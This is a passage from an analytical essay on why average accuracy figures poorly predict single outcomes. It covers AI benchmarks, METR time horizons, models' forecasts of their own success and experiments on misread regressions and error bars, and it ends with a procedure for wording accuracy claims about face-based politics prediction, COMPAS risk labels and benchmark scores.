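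The failures were also concentrated in questions that depend on visual perception, which produced 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text questions. Someone who uses a model only for text can probably expect fewer elementary mistakes than the overall score suggests, and someone who uses it to read charts should expect more.

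### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses their ability as a length of time instead of a percentage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks on which the model should succeed half the time. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the figure is not how long a model can work unattended, as people sometimes assume.

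METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when the two chances are equal. A more capable model has a higher a, and b measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero.

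OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results. These two points determine the whole curve, so the task lengths for other success rates can be calculated from them.

| Chance of success | Task length for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
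| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

The last three rows extend the curve to success rates that METR does not report. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape in this range. Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are not much harder for AI models. GPT-5 may therefore do little better on 9-minute tasks than on 25-minute ones.

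Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that these capabilities are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. If success declines with task length as it did for GPT-5, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of a little over two hours and 90% on tasks of about 50 minutes. METR says the trends for 50% and 80% horizons have been very similar, which makes this estimate a reasonable rough guide.

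### How exact a horizon is

Long horizons are hard to measure because there are few long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, partly because the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. By May 2026, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

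Estimated time horizons also depend on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) then examined the human times, which METR's method treats as exact. If they were all too high or too low by about as much as people differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people who failed the tasks would raise horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the evidence for rapid progress is much stronger than the evidence for any single horizon.

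Because tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models, Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and equal steps on the chart. They don't dispute the exponential growth.

### What a horizon leaves out about one task

Even if METR knew exactly that a model's time horizon was 12 hours, a user with a 12-hour task would know only that the model had a 50% chance of success. That could mean that the model succeeds in half of its attempts at every such task, or that it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss,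 six attempts at one task would all have had the same result only 3% of the time.

A single trial is therefore much more informative than the horizon. Suppose GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on a random task in the range with mixed results. After one success, its chance of success on a second attempt at the same task is 83%, and after one failure it is 17%. This only helps users who can tell whether the first attempt succeeded.

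METR also measures the horizon on self-contained tasks with clear instructions, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whereas most real work is messier. The people whose times METR records are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

In other kinds of work, a task's length can be a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite one analysis that found only a low correlation between how long people take and how often AI succeeds on video-understanding tasks, and another that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon for such work would be hard to interpret, because a model would succeed on many long tasks and fail on many short ones.

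In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons from benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam compares horizons at 80% success with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are shaky because Naam estimated the 80% horizons from the models' scores on a general index instead of using measured ones, and because the internal data cover different work. But it is plausible that benchmarks overstate practical ability, since METR's own research found that AI models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

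### Predicting success from what a task demands

Knowing the type of task narrows the reference class. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, take this much further by describing each instance, meaning each individual question or task, according to the abilities it requires. They applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. It has three steps:

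1. **Rate the demands.** An automated process uses 18 written rubrics to rate how much an instance demands of various kinds, such as knowledge and reasoning.
2. **Build an ability profile.** The model attempts many rated instances, and its results show how well it copes with each kind of demand.
3. **Predict success on a new instance.** After rating the new instance on the same scales, the researchers use the ratings to estimate whether the model will succeed.

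A made-up example with only two scales shows why this can be better than using the average. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 instances and gets 900 right.

| Demands of the instance | Instances | Right answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge, little reasoning | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| Much knowledge, little reasoning | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Little knowledge, much reasoning | 150 | 105 | 70% |
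| Much knowledge, much reasoning | 50 | 11 | 22% |

No row has a score equal to the 90% average. The model is much more reliable on tasks of the first kind than the benchmark score suggests, and it is likely to fail on tasks of the last kind. The profile also shows that its main weakness is reasoning, particularly on tasks that also require knowledge.

As with Daniel, narrower groups soon become too small. Dividing each of 18 scales into just "little" and "much" would create more than 260,000 combinations, most of which would contain no instances, so a predictor has to learn from instances with similar demands.

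Zhou and colleagues compared predictions based on demand ratings with those of two methods that learn directly from the text of the questions. One uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and the other fine-tunes a language model. The predictions based on demand ratings were better, especially for tasks and benchmarks not used to train the predictors. Predicting results on new tasks is harder, but also more relevant to users, whose own work is rarely in a benchmark. The text-based methods probably did worse because a predictor trained on raw text can learn that a familiar benchmark's questions are easy without learning what makes them easy.

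Better predictions may still be unreliable for individual tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of a company's tasks, and a predictor distinguishes its successes from its failures with an AUC of 0.80. If the predictor's scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the model will succeed on about 93% of the higher-scoring half of tasks and 67% of the other half. A company with thousands of tasks could save a lot of work by giving the model the higher-scoring half and having people do the rest. But the model would still fail about one in 15 of the tasks it was given, and the company could not tell from the AUC which ones those would be.

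The method also misses differences between instances that the 18 scales do not record, so two instances can differ despite having the same ratings. A model can succeed on one attempt at an instance and fail on the next, which no description of the instance could predict. Each new model also has to attempt a large set of rated instances before anyone can draw up its profile.

### Models' forecasts of their own success

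It would be simpler to ask the model whether it can do the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in three experiments with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

In the first, they asked each model for the probability that it would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then separately had it attempt them. Every model was overconfident, meaning that its average stated probability was higher than its success rate. Most still had an AUC above 0.5, so they tended to give higher probabilities to tasks they went on to solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

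The second experiment tested whether the forecasts were good enough to act on. Each model was offered nine contracts for programming tasks, one after another. It could decline a contract or accept it, gaining a dollar if it succeeded and losing a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, while one that predicted its results perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

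Overconfidence can eliminate the gain from a good ranking here. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the tasks in one half of the set and 30% in the other. If it states those probabilities, it accepts only the contracts in the first half and earns an average of 20 cents per contract offered. If it states 90% and 60% instead, it accepts every contract and earns nothing on average. Its AUC is 0.70 in both cases.

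After several failures, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still accepted almost as many contracts as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth contract, and its profits rose even though its AUC did not improve. All the models remained overconfident despite having failed on half the earlier tasks. Barkan and colleagues found that the decisions were roughly rational given the stated probabilities, so the main problem was the probabilities themselves.

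In the third experiment, the researchers used 500 longer software tasks and asked the models for a new forecast after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only one of the ten models, GPT-4o, became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the models became more familiar with a task. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing a task than after the first step. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

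The most recent models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old, and Barkan and colleagues warned that calibration could improve rapidly. But more capable models in their data often made no better forecasts, so general progress is not evidence that calibration has improved. A company that wants to use a model's own forecasts should first compare them with results on the company's tasks. If the forecasts rank tasks well but are too high, the company can correct them, for example by treating a stated 90% as 70%.

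### Choosing between the leading models

Users also rely on benchmarks to predict how models will do on other benchmarks or on real work, usually because models that score high on one test tend to score high on the next. But even with a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of second scores among models with the same first score is typically about 44% of the standard deviation among all models.

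The correlation also depends on which models are compared. It will usually be high if they range from small, old models to the newest and largest, because the newest are better at almost everything. The wide range of ages raised the correlation for SleepFM's age estimates in the same way. Someone choosing a model today is comparing only the few best, and the correlation among those may be lower.

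Suppose the scores on both benchmarks have a standard deviation of 1 across all models and correlate 0.9. The part of the second score that the first predicts then has a standard deviation of 0.9, and the remainder has one of 0.44. If the leading models are spread over only 30% of the full range on the first benchmark, the predictable part shrinks to 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. The remainder does not shrink, so the correlation among the leading models is

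r = 0.27 / √(0.27² + 0.44²) = 0.53

Among all models, the one with the higher first score would also have the higher second score in about 86% of pairs. Among the leading models, this falls to 68%. If they covered only a tenth of the range, the correlation would be 0.20 and the first benchmark would pick the better model just 56% of the time. (These percentages assume bell curves, which a handful of leading models can't really follow.)

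In *Humanity's First Exam*, 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 98.5% and 100% when any success in several tries counted. Their consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A buyer who saw only the first set of scores would think the models were nearly interchangeable.

As with Kennaway's typists, a high correlation across models doesn't show what happens when a developer improves one model's score. Training a model specifically for one benchmark may raise its score there without making it better at anything else, even if models with higher scores on that benchmark have always been better at other tasks in the past.

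The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index to reduce the influence of any one test's quirks. The index still describes general ability, not performance at a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave tasks from Epoch's own work to six models, including the two at the top of the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

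Results on one organisation's tasks may be a poor guide to results on another's, but any company can run a similar test. If a model succeeds on 45 of 50 tasks sampled from a company's own work, the 95% interval for its success rate is 79–96%. This interval is much wider than the one for a large public benchmark, but it estimates the rate the company needs to know. Running each task several times would also show whether the model always fails the same ones.

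## How presentation misleads readers and how to word an accuracy claim

If a model succeeds on 45 of 50 tasks, an interval of 79–96% is a range for its average success rate. Testing the model on more tasks would narrow the range but would not make the result on the next task easier to predict. In experiments, even readers with statistical training took a precise average as a sign that single outcomes are predictable.

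### Economists reading a regression table

Soyer and Hogarth (2010), in *Econometrics and decision making*, gave 257 academic economists an invented regression. In it, a person chooses how much of a costly activity, X, to do and receives a payoff, Y, that rises by about one unit for each unit of X. The economists saw a table like those in economics journals, with the estimated slope (1.001), its standard error (0.033), the sample size (1,000) and the explained variance (50%).

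Although the slope is estimated very precisely, individual payoffs vary widely around the prediction. Payoffs have a standard deviation of 40.78, and half their variance is unexplained, so their standard deviation around the prediction is √(40.78² × 0.5), or about 29. The economists were asked how much X a person needs for a 95% chance of a positive payoff. The expected payoff must be 1.645 × 29 above zero, which requires an X of about 47, but 72% of the economists gave a number below 10.

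Another question was how likely someone with X = 1 is to get more than 0.936, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the slope. The answer is 51%, because the expected payoff is about 1.3, and the difference between 1.3 and 0.936 is tiny compared with the spread of 29. But 60% of the economists gave an answer above 80%. They had treated the interval for the slope as an interval for one person's payoff.

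Soyer and Hogarth gave other economists a regression that explained only 25% of the variance, or showed them the results in a different form.

| What the economists saw | Explained variance | Said an X below 10 was enough | Said "over 80%" when the answer was 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 50% | 72% | 60% |
| Table | 25% | 67% | 63% |
| Table, scatter plot and spread of errors | 50% | 61% | 63% |
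| Table, scatter plot and spread of errors | 25% | 41% | 49% |
| Scatter plot only | 50% | 3% | 9% |
| Scatter plot only | 25% | 7% | 7% |

With the weaker regression, the X needed for a positive payoff rises from about 47 to 82, but the economists who saw only the table gave much the same answers as before. Adding a scatter plot helped somewhat. Removing the table eliminated nearly all the errors, so the economists who saw both probably paid little attention to the plot. Those who saw only the plot also finished in about half the time, although many complained that they didn't have enough information.

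Soyer and Hogarth contacted 3,013 economists, but only 9% completed the survey, and the completion rate was somewhat higher among those who got only the plot. That could explain a small difference between the groups, but hardly one between 72% and 3%. Professors did no better than junior staff. Econometricians, who specialise in this kind of analysis, did better than average, but only about half of them answered accurately when they had the table.

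Readers of real papers often have less information. Soyer and Hogarth found 111 articles with linear regressions in four leading journals. Of these, 38% included a scatter plot and 9% gave the spread of the errors.

### Error bars

*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) reports a similar test with 2,351 members of the public. Participants imagined competing to slide a boulder furthest across ice for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slides 104 metres on average, while their opponent's slides 100. Single slides of either boulder have a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder wins only 57% of the time.

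Half of the participants saw a chart with 95% confidence intervals for the two averages. With 1,000 slides of each boulder, these intervals extend less than a metre either way, so the two bars are far apart. The other half saw 95% prediction intervals, which extend 30 metres either way and overlap almost completely. On average, people who saw confidence intervals put their chance of winning at 86%, and people who saw prediction intervals put it at 67%. The first group offered 80 Ice Dollars for the boulder and the second offered 50, although the extra chance of winning was worth only 17.5.

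A fuller caption describing both kinds of interval helped only a little. With it, the average offers were 72 and 54.

In a second experiment, with 2,400 participants, Hofman and colleagues added two more displays. One showed the confidence intervals on an axis long enough for the whole range of single slides, and the average offer fell from 88 to 70. The other was an animation that showed a new random slide of each boulder several times a second. People who saw it offered 49, about the same as people who saw prediction intervals (52).

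Participants also showed where they thought 100 slides of each boulder would land. They got the averages about right whichever chart they had seen, so they understood the size of the effect in metres. But those who had seen confidence intervals put the slides too close together, which means they underestimated how much single slides vary.

*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) had already found that such animations help people compare two or three quantities, but are mostly no better than the static charts for questions about a single quantity. Other unusual displays have done worse. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians’ Understanding of Measurement Error*, charts that used blur or colour to show how uncertain a test score was mostly confused the teachers in one study.

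Experts make the same mistake as the public. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw a finding presented with the uncertainty of the averages, the variation in individual outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the uncertainty of the averages could greatly overestimate the effect of a treatment. Showing both made participants' judgements more accurate and, on average, left their other impressions of the finding unchanged. Researchers can therefore plot individual outcomes with little risk of making their work look weak.

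### What the chance of winning leaves out

In the blog post *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*, Dean Eckles (2023) accepts the main finding of this research but objects to one of its measures. That measure, the chance that a random treated person does better than a random untreated one, is the same quantity as the AUC. Hofman and colleagues described it as the probability that the treatment provides a benefit, which is a different quantity. If the special boulder adds exactly four metres to every slide, it benefits every player who rents it, even though those players win only 57% of the time.

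Eckles repeats an example by the statistician David Hand in which the two figures point in opposite directions. Higher numbers are better.

| Patient | Result without treatment | Result with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |

Two of the three patients do better with the treatment. But if we compare each treated result with each untreated one, the treated result is higher in only three of the nine pairs. Neither figure is enough to decide whether to use the treatment, because the first patient loses far more than the other two gain.

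Only winning matters in the boulder game, so a player needs the 57% figure. A patient usually wants to know whether a drug will improve on what would have happened without it, and the chance of doing better than a stranger is a poor guide to that.

A prediction interval can also mislead readers. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) describes a simulated trial with 50,000 participants and a treatment that cures 3% of people, harms 1% and has no effect on the rest. The estimated average effect is a gain of 2.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 2.2. Yet the 95% prediction interval for the effect on one person is exactly zero. About 1% of untreated people and 3% of treated people had the good outcome, so the treatment can have changed the outcome for at most about 4% of people, few enough for a 95% interval to exclude.

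Someone who saw only the prediction interval might dismiss the treatment, even though giving it to 50,000 people would produce about 1,000 more good outcomes. This is a strong reason to report both the average and the variation.

### An older explanation

People overestimate how predictable individuals are even without a misleading chart. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) argued that people predict the outcome that most resembles the evidence and fail to move their prediction towards the average when the evidence is weak.

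Experienced officers who assessed candidates for the Israeli army's officer school were asked to predict each successful candidate's final grade. The officers knew that research had put the correlation between such predictions and actual results at only .20 to .40. Since the best prediction is r times the score, in standard units, their predictions should have had 20–40% of the spread of the real grades. Instead, the distributions of predicted and real grades were virtually identical, except that the officers predicted too few failures.

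In another experiment, people read short sketches of schoolboys and guessed which subject each had gone on to study in graduate school. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that such guesses are right about 55% of the time and told another group about 27%. The second group was less confident, but on average still gave its first choices a 56% chance of being right. It also gave no more weight than the first group to how many students each subject has. Printing an accuracy figure beside a prediction may therefore do little to change how people use it.

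### A procedure for wording a claim

These results suggest that an accuracy claim should describe what happens in individual cases, so that readers don't have to infer it from an average. A writer can do this in six steps.

1. Name the cases, the outcome and the period, and mention any large group that the researchers left out.
2. Choose a verb that matches the evidence.
3. Give the typical error for one case, next to the error of a baseline that ignores all information about the individual.
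4. If the tool flags cases, give the base rate, the cut-off, the PPV and the rate among cases it does not flag.
5. Report how much the result for the same case changes between equally good models or repeated runs.
6. Name a decision for which this accuracy is enough.

The first step is to avoid claims about what a model has learned. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a case study of detecting pneumonia in children, warns that a model can score well on medical images by using text markers in the image or signs of which hospital it came from. A high score on one collection of X-rays therefore supports the claim that the model "separated the pneumonia images in this collection from the others", but not yet the claim that it "detects pneumonia".

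For the second step, the table gives wordings that match four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A correlation clearly above zero | "People with higher scores tend to have more of the outcome" |
| An AUC of 0.72 | "Given one person with the outcome and one without, it scores the first higher 72% of the time" |
| Good calibration among similar people | "Of people to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome" |
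| A PPV of 47% at a stated cut-off | "Of the people it flags, 47% have the outcome" |

"Predicts" is worth avoiding because it fits all four rows. The 2018 essay *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix*, about how researchers measure medical AI, gives the example of a patient who is told he will probably get cancer because the model has an AUC of 0.9. From the AUC, he learns only that people who don't get the cancer tend to receive lower scores than people who do. In a typical pair of one person who gets the cancer and one who doesn't, the risks could be 90% and 20%, or 19% and 17%.

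The third step needs a baseline because an error or a success rate can look good when the task is easy. In the SleepFM data, for example, predicting "no dementia" for everyone was right 96% of the time. The natural baseline is to guess the average for everyone when predicting a quantity, and the more common answer when predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

An accuracy claim should state the PPV because few readers can calculate it. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* describes an online survey in which most participants correctly answered theoretical questions about interpreting test results but could not calculate a PPV. In a study described in the Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds*, clinicians estimated that a healthy 45-year-old with no risk factors had a 50% chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram, when the actual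 chance is under 10%.

Readers who are given a base rate and a test result are unlikely to combine them correctly on their own. Kahneman and Tversky gave people short descriptions of men and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. The average answer was 50% when people were told that 30 of the 100 men in the pool were engineers, and 55% when they were told that 70 were.

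The cut-off matters as much as the base rate. *RadSight* (2026), a paper on AI models that read medical scans, reports that one model recognised 96% of negative cases but only 30% of positive ones, and never gave a positive answer for four of the diseases. In a comparison by disease, accuracy on positive cases changed by a median of 51 percentage points, while the AUC changed by half a point.

For the fifth step, a writer could use the range of a patient's risk estimates across models or the share of models that disagree with the majority's recommendation, both measures from Barreñada and colleagues. With AI models, the share of tasks on which repeated runs give different results serves the same purpose.

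The last step involves a value judgement that a tool's developer often isn't the right person to make. The 2018 essay points out that users weigh the mistakes differently and so need different cut-offs. A developer can still state the relative weight a cut-off gives to the two kinds of mistake, and let doctors and patients decide whether they agree.

### Faces and politics

Ellwood's headline about Kosinski's study claimed that facial recognition "can predict a person's political orientation with 72% accuracy". By this procedure it becomes:

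> An algorithm compared pairs of profile pictures of American dating-site users, one a self-described liberal and the other a self-described conservative. It rated the conservative's face as more conservative in 72% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Given one picture at a time, it would classify an estimated 66% of these users correctly, compared with 54% for calling everyone conservative. The study left out the half of users who were neither.

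The new version loses the suggestion that the software can read a stranger's politics. It also loses some force, since 66% against 54% is a modest improvement. But it still reports a real finding, and a reader can now tell what would happen with one photograph. (The 66% assumes bell curves, hence "estimated".)

The fifth step is missing, because it would require knowing how often two photographs of the same person get the same label.

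This accuracy may be enough for a campaign deciding where to send advertisements, but not for an employer or a border official judging one person.

### The "high risk" label

A judge might read that a defendant "is at high risk of violence". If the label comes from COMPAS and the best available figures are those from Broward County, the report could instead say:

> COMPAS put this defendant in its "high risk" category for violence. Among defendants it scored in Broward County, Florida, 47 in 100 people in that category were arrested for violence within two years, compared with 12 in 100 of the others. Of all those arrested for violence, 60% were not in the category.

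The new wording omits "high", which expressed the developer's opinion about how much risk is too much. The statement is also no longer about the defendant alone, since it describes what happened to other people with the same label. From it, the judge learns that the label is informative, which the warning proposed by Pollanen leaves out, and that slightly more than half of the people who had the label were not arrested for violence.

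The judge also learns that the figures come from Florida. Where the rate of violent arrests is only 3%, the figure for people with the label would be closer to 12 in 100 than 47, which is a much weaker case for detention. A court that sees only the words "high risk" can't tell which of these situations it is in.

The statement still doesn't show whether another tool of similar quality would have put this defendant in the same category. Few courts could check this, because they would need the defendant's answers and access to several tools.

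### A benchmark score

"The best AI models answer 97% of easy questions correctly" is a fair summary of one result from *Humanity's First Exam*, but someone who plans to rely on such a model needs more:

On 544 test questions that most people find easy, the five best AI models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. Across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, they were consistently right 86% of the time on average. Most of the wrong answers were on questions that depend on seeing details in a picture. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one older model had got wrong.

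The claim is now about 544 particular Questions rather than easy questions in general, and it includes the less flattering 86% alongside the 97%. A company can learn from the last two sentences where mistakes are most likely and how the researchers chose the questions.

Some of the steps need adapting. There is no PPV here because nothing is being flagged. If the company used a predictor to decide which tasks to give the model, it would need a PPV, which would be the share of those tasks on which the model succeeded. The most useful baseline is another model the company could use instead, since consistency on this test varied widely between models.

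These scores are good enough for drawing up a shortlist, but leaving a model to do a long job unattended would require a trial on the company's own tasks.

### Reporting guidance

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for medical researchers reporting studies of prediction models, already covers much of this. As *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* summarises it, authors should describe the evaluation data, discrimination (how well the model separates people with and without the outcome), calibration, thresholds and uncertainty. These items correspond roughly to the first, second and fourth steps.

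The word "uncertainty" needs care because researchers usually express it as a confidence interval around an AUC or another average. Such an interval is necessary, but intervals of this kind misled the economists and the boulder players. The fifth step requires showing how widely one patient's risk estimate would vary between equally good models, which this interval does not show.

In their paper on ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the outcome. This comes closer to the displays that worked in the experiments, because readers can see how much the two groups overlap. The paper also recommends reporting a measure of clinical usefulness, which accounts for how bad each kind of mistake is and so helps with the sixth step.

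AI evaluations vary more in what they report. If Frohnapfel and colleagues read the EU's AI Act correctly, its rules for high-risk systems would cover much of the third and fifth steps. METR publishes 80% time horizons as well as 50% ones, and Kelly and colleagues scored consistency separately from single tries. Both practices help users better judge how reliable a model is.

Adding only a confidence interval to a benchmark score would help less. If the 544 questions were independent, a score of 97% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. But a reader could still easily take "97%, plus or minus 1.4" to mean that the model is almost certain to get the next question right, whatever it is.

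Unlike checklists such as TRIPOD+AI, which apply to whole papers, the procedure applies to the one or two sentences that most people will read. A paper can define its figures correctly and still lead to a misleading headline, as Kosinski's did.

### What the procedure costs

The rewritten claim about faces has 72 words, and few editors would accept it in place of Ellwood's 12-word headline. When space is short, the verb and the cases the percentage refers to matter most. For example, "Algorithm picks out the conservative in 72% of liberal–conservative photo pairs" is true and no longer than the original headline. The article can then give the figure for single photographs.

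Longer statements may also go unread or have little effect. The economists who had both a table and a scatter plot still made many of the same mistakes, and the fuller captions in the boulder experiment only partly corrected the impression the chart made. Those experiments tested tables, charts and captions, so they can't show how much a reworded headline or risk report would help.

Often the necessary figures don't exist. Many studies report an AUC without a cut-off, and the PPV depends on a base rate that a court or hospital may never have measured. Measuring how stable one person's result is requires training several models or running the same one repeatedly, which an outsider usually can't do with a commercial product. A writer can sometimes estimate a missing figure, as with the 66% for single photographs, but should label it as an estimate.

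A writer who cannot even estimate the missing figures can still make a weaker claim. With only an AUC, they can say that a tool ranks people better than chance, and by how much. A seller who wants to claim that a tool identifies who will reoffend, or which tasks a model will get right, would have to collect the missing figures first.
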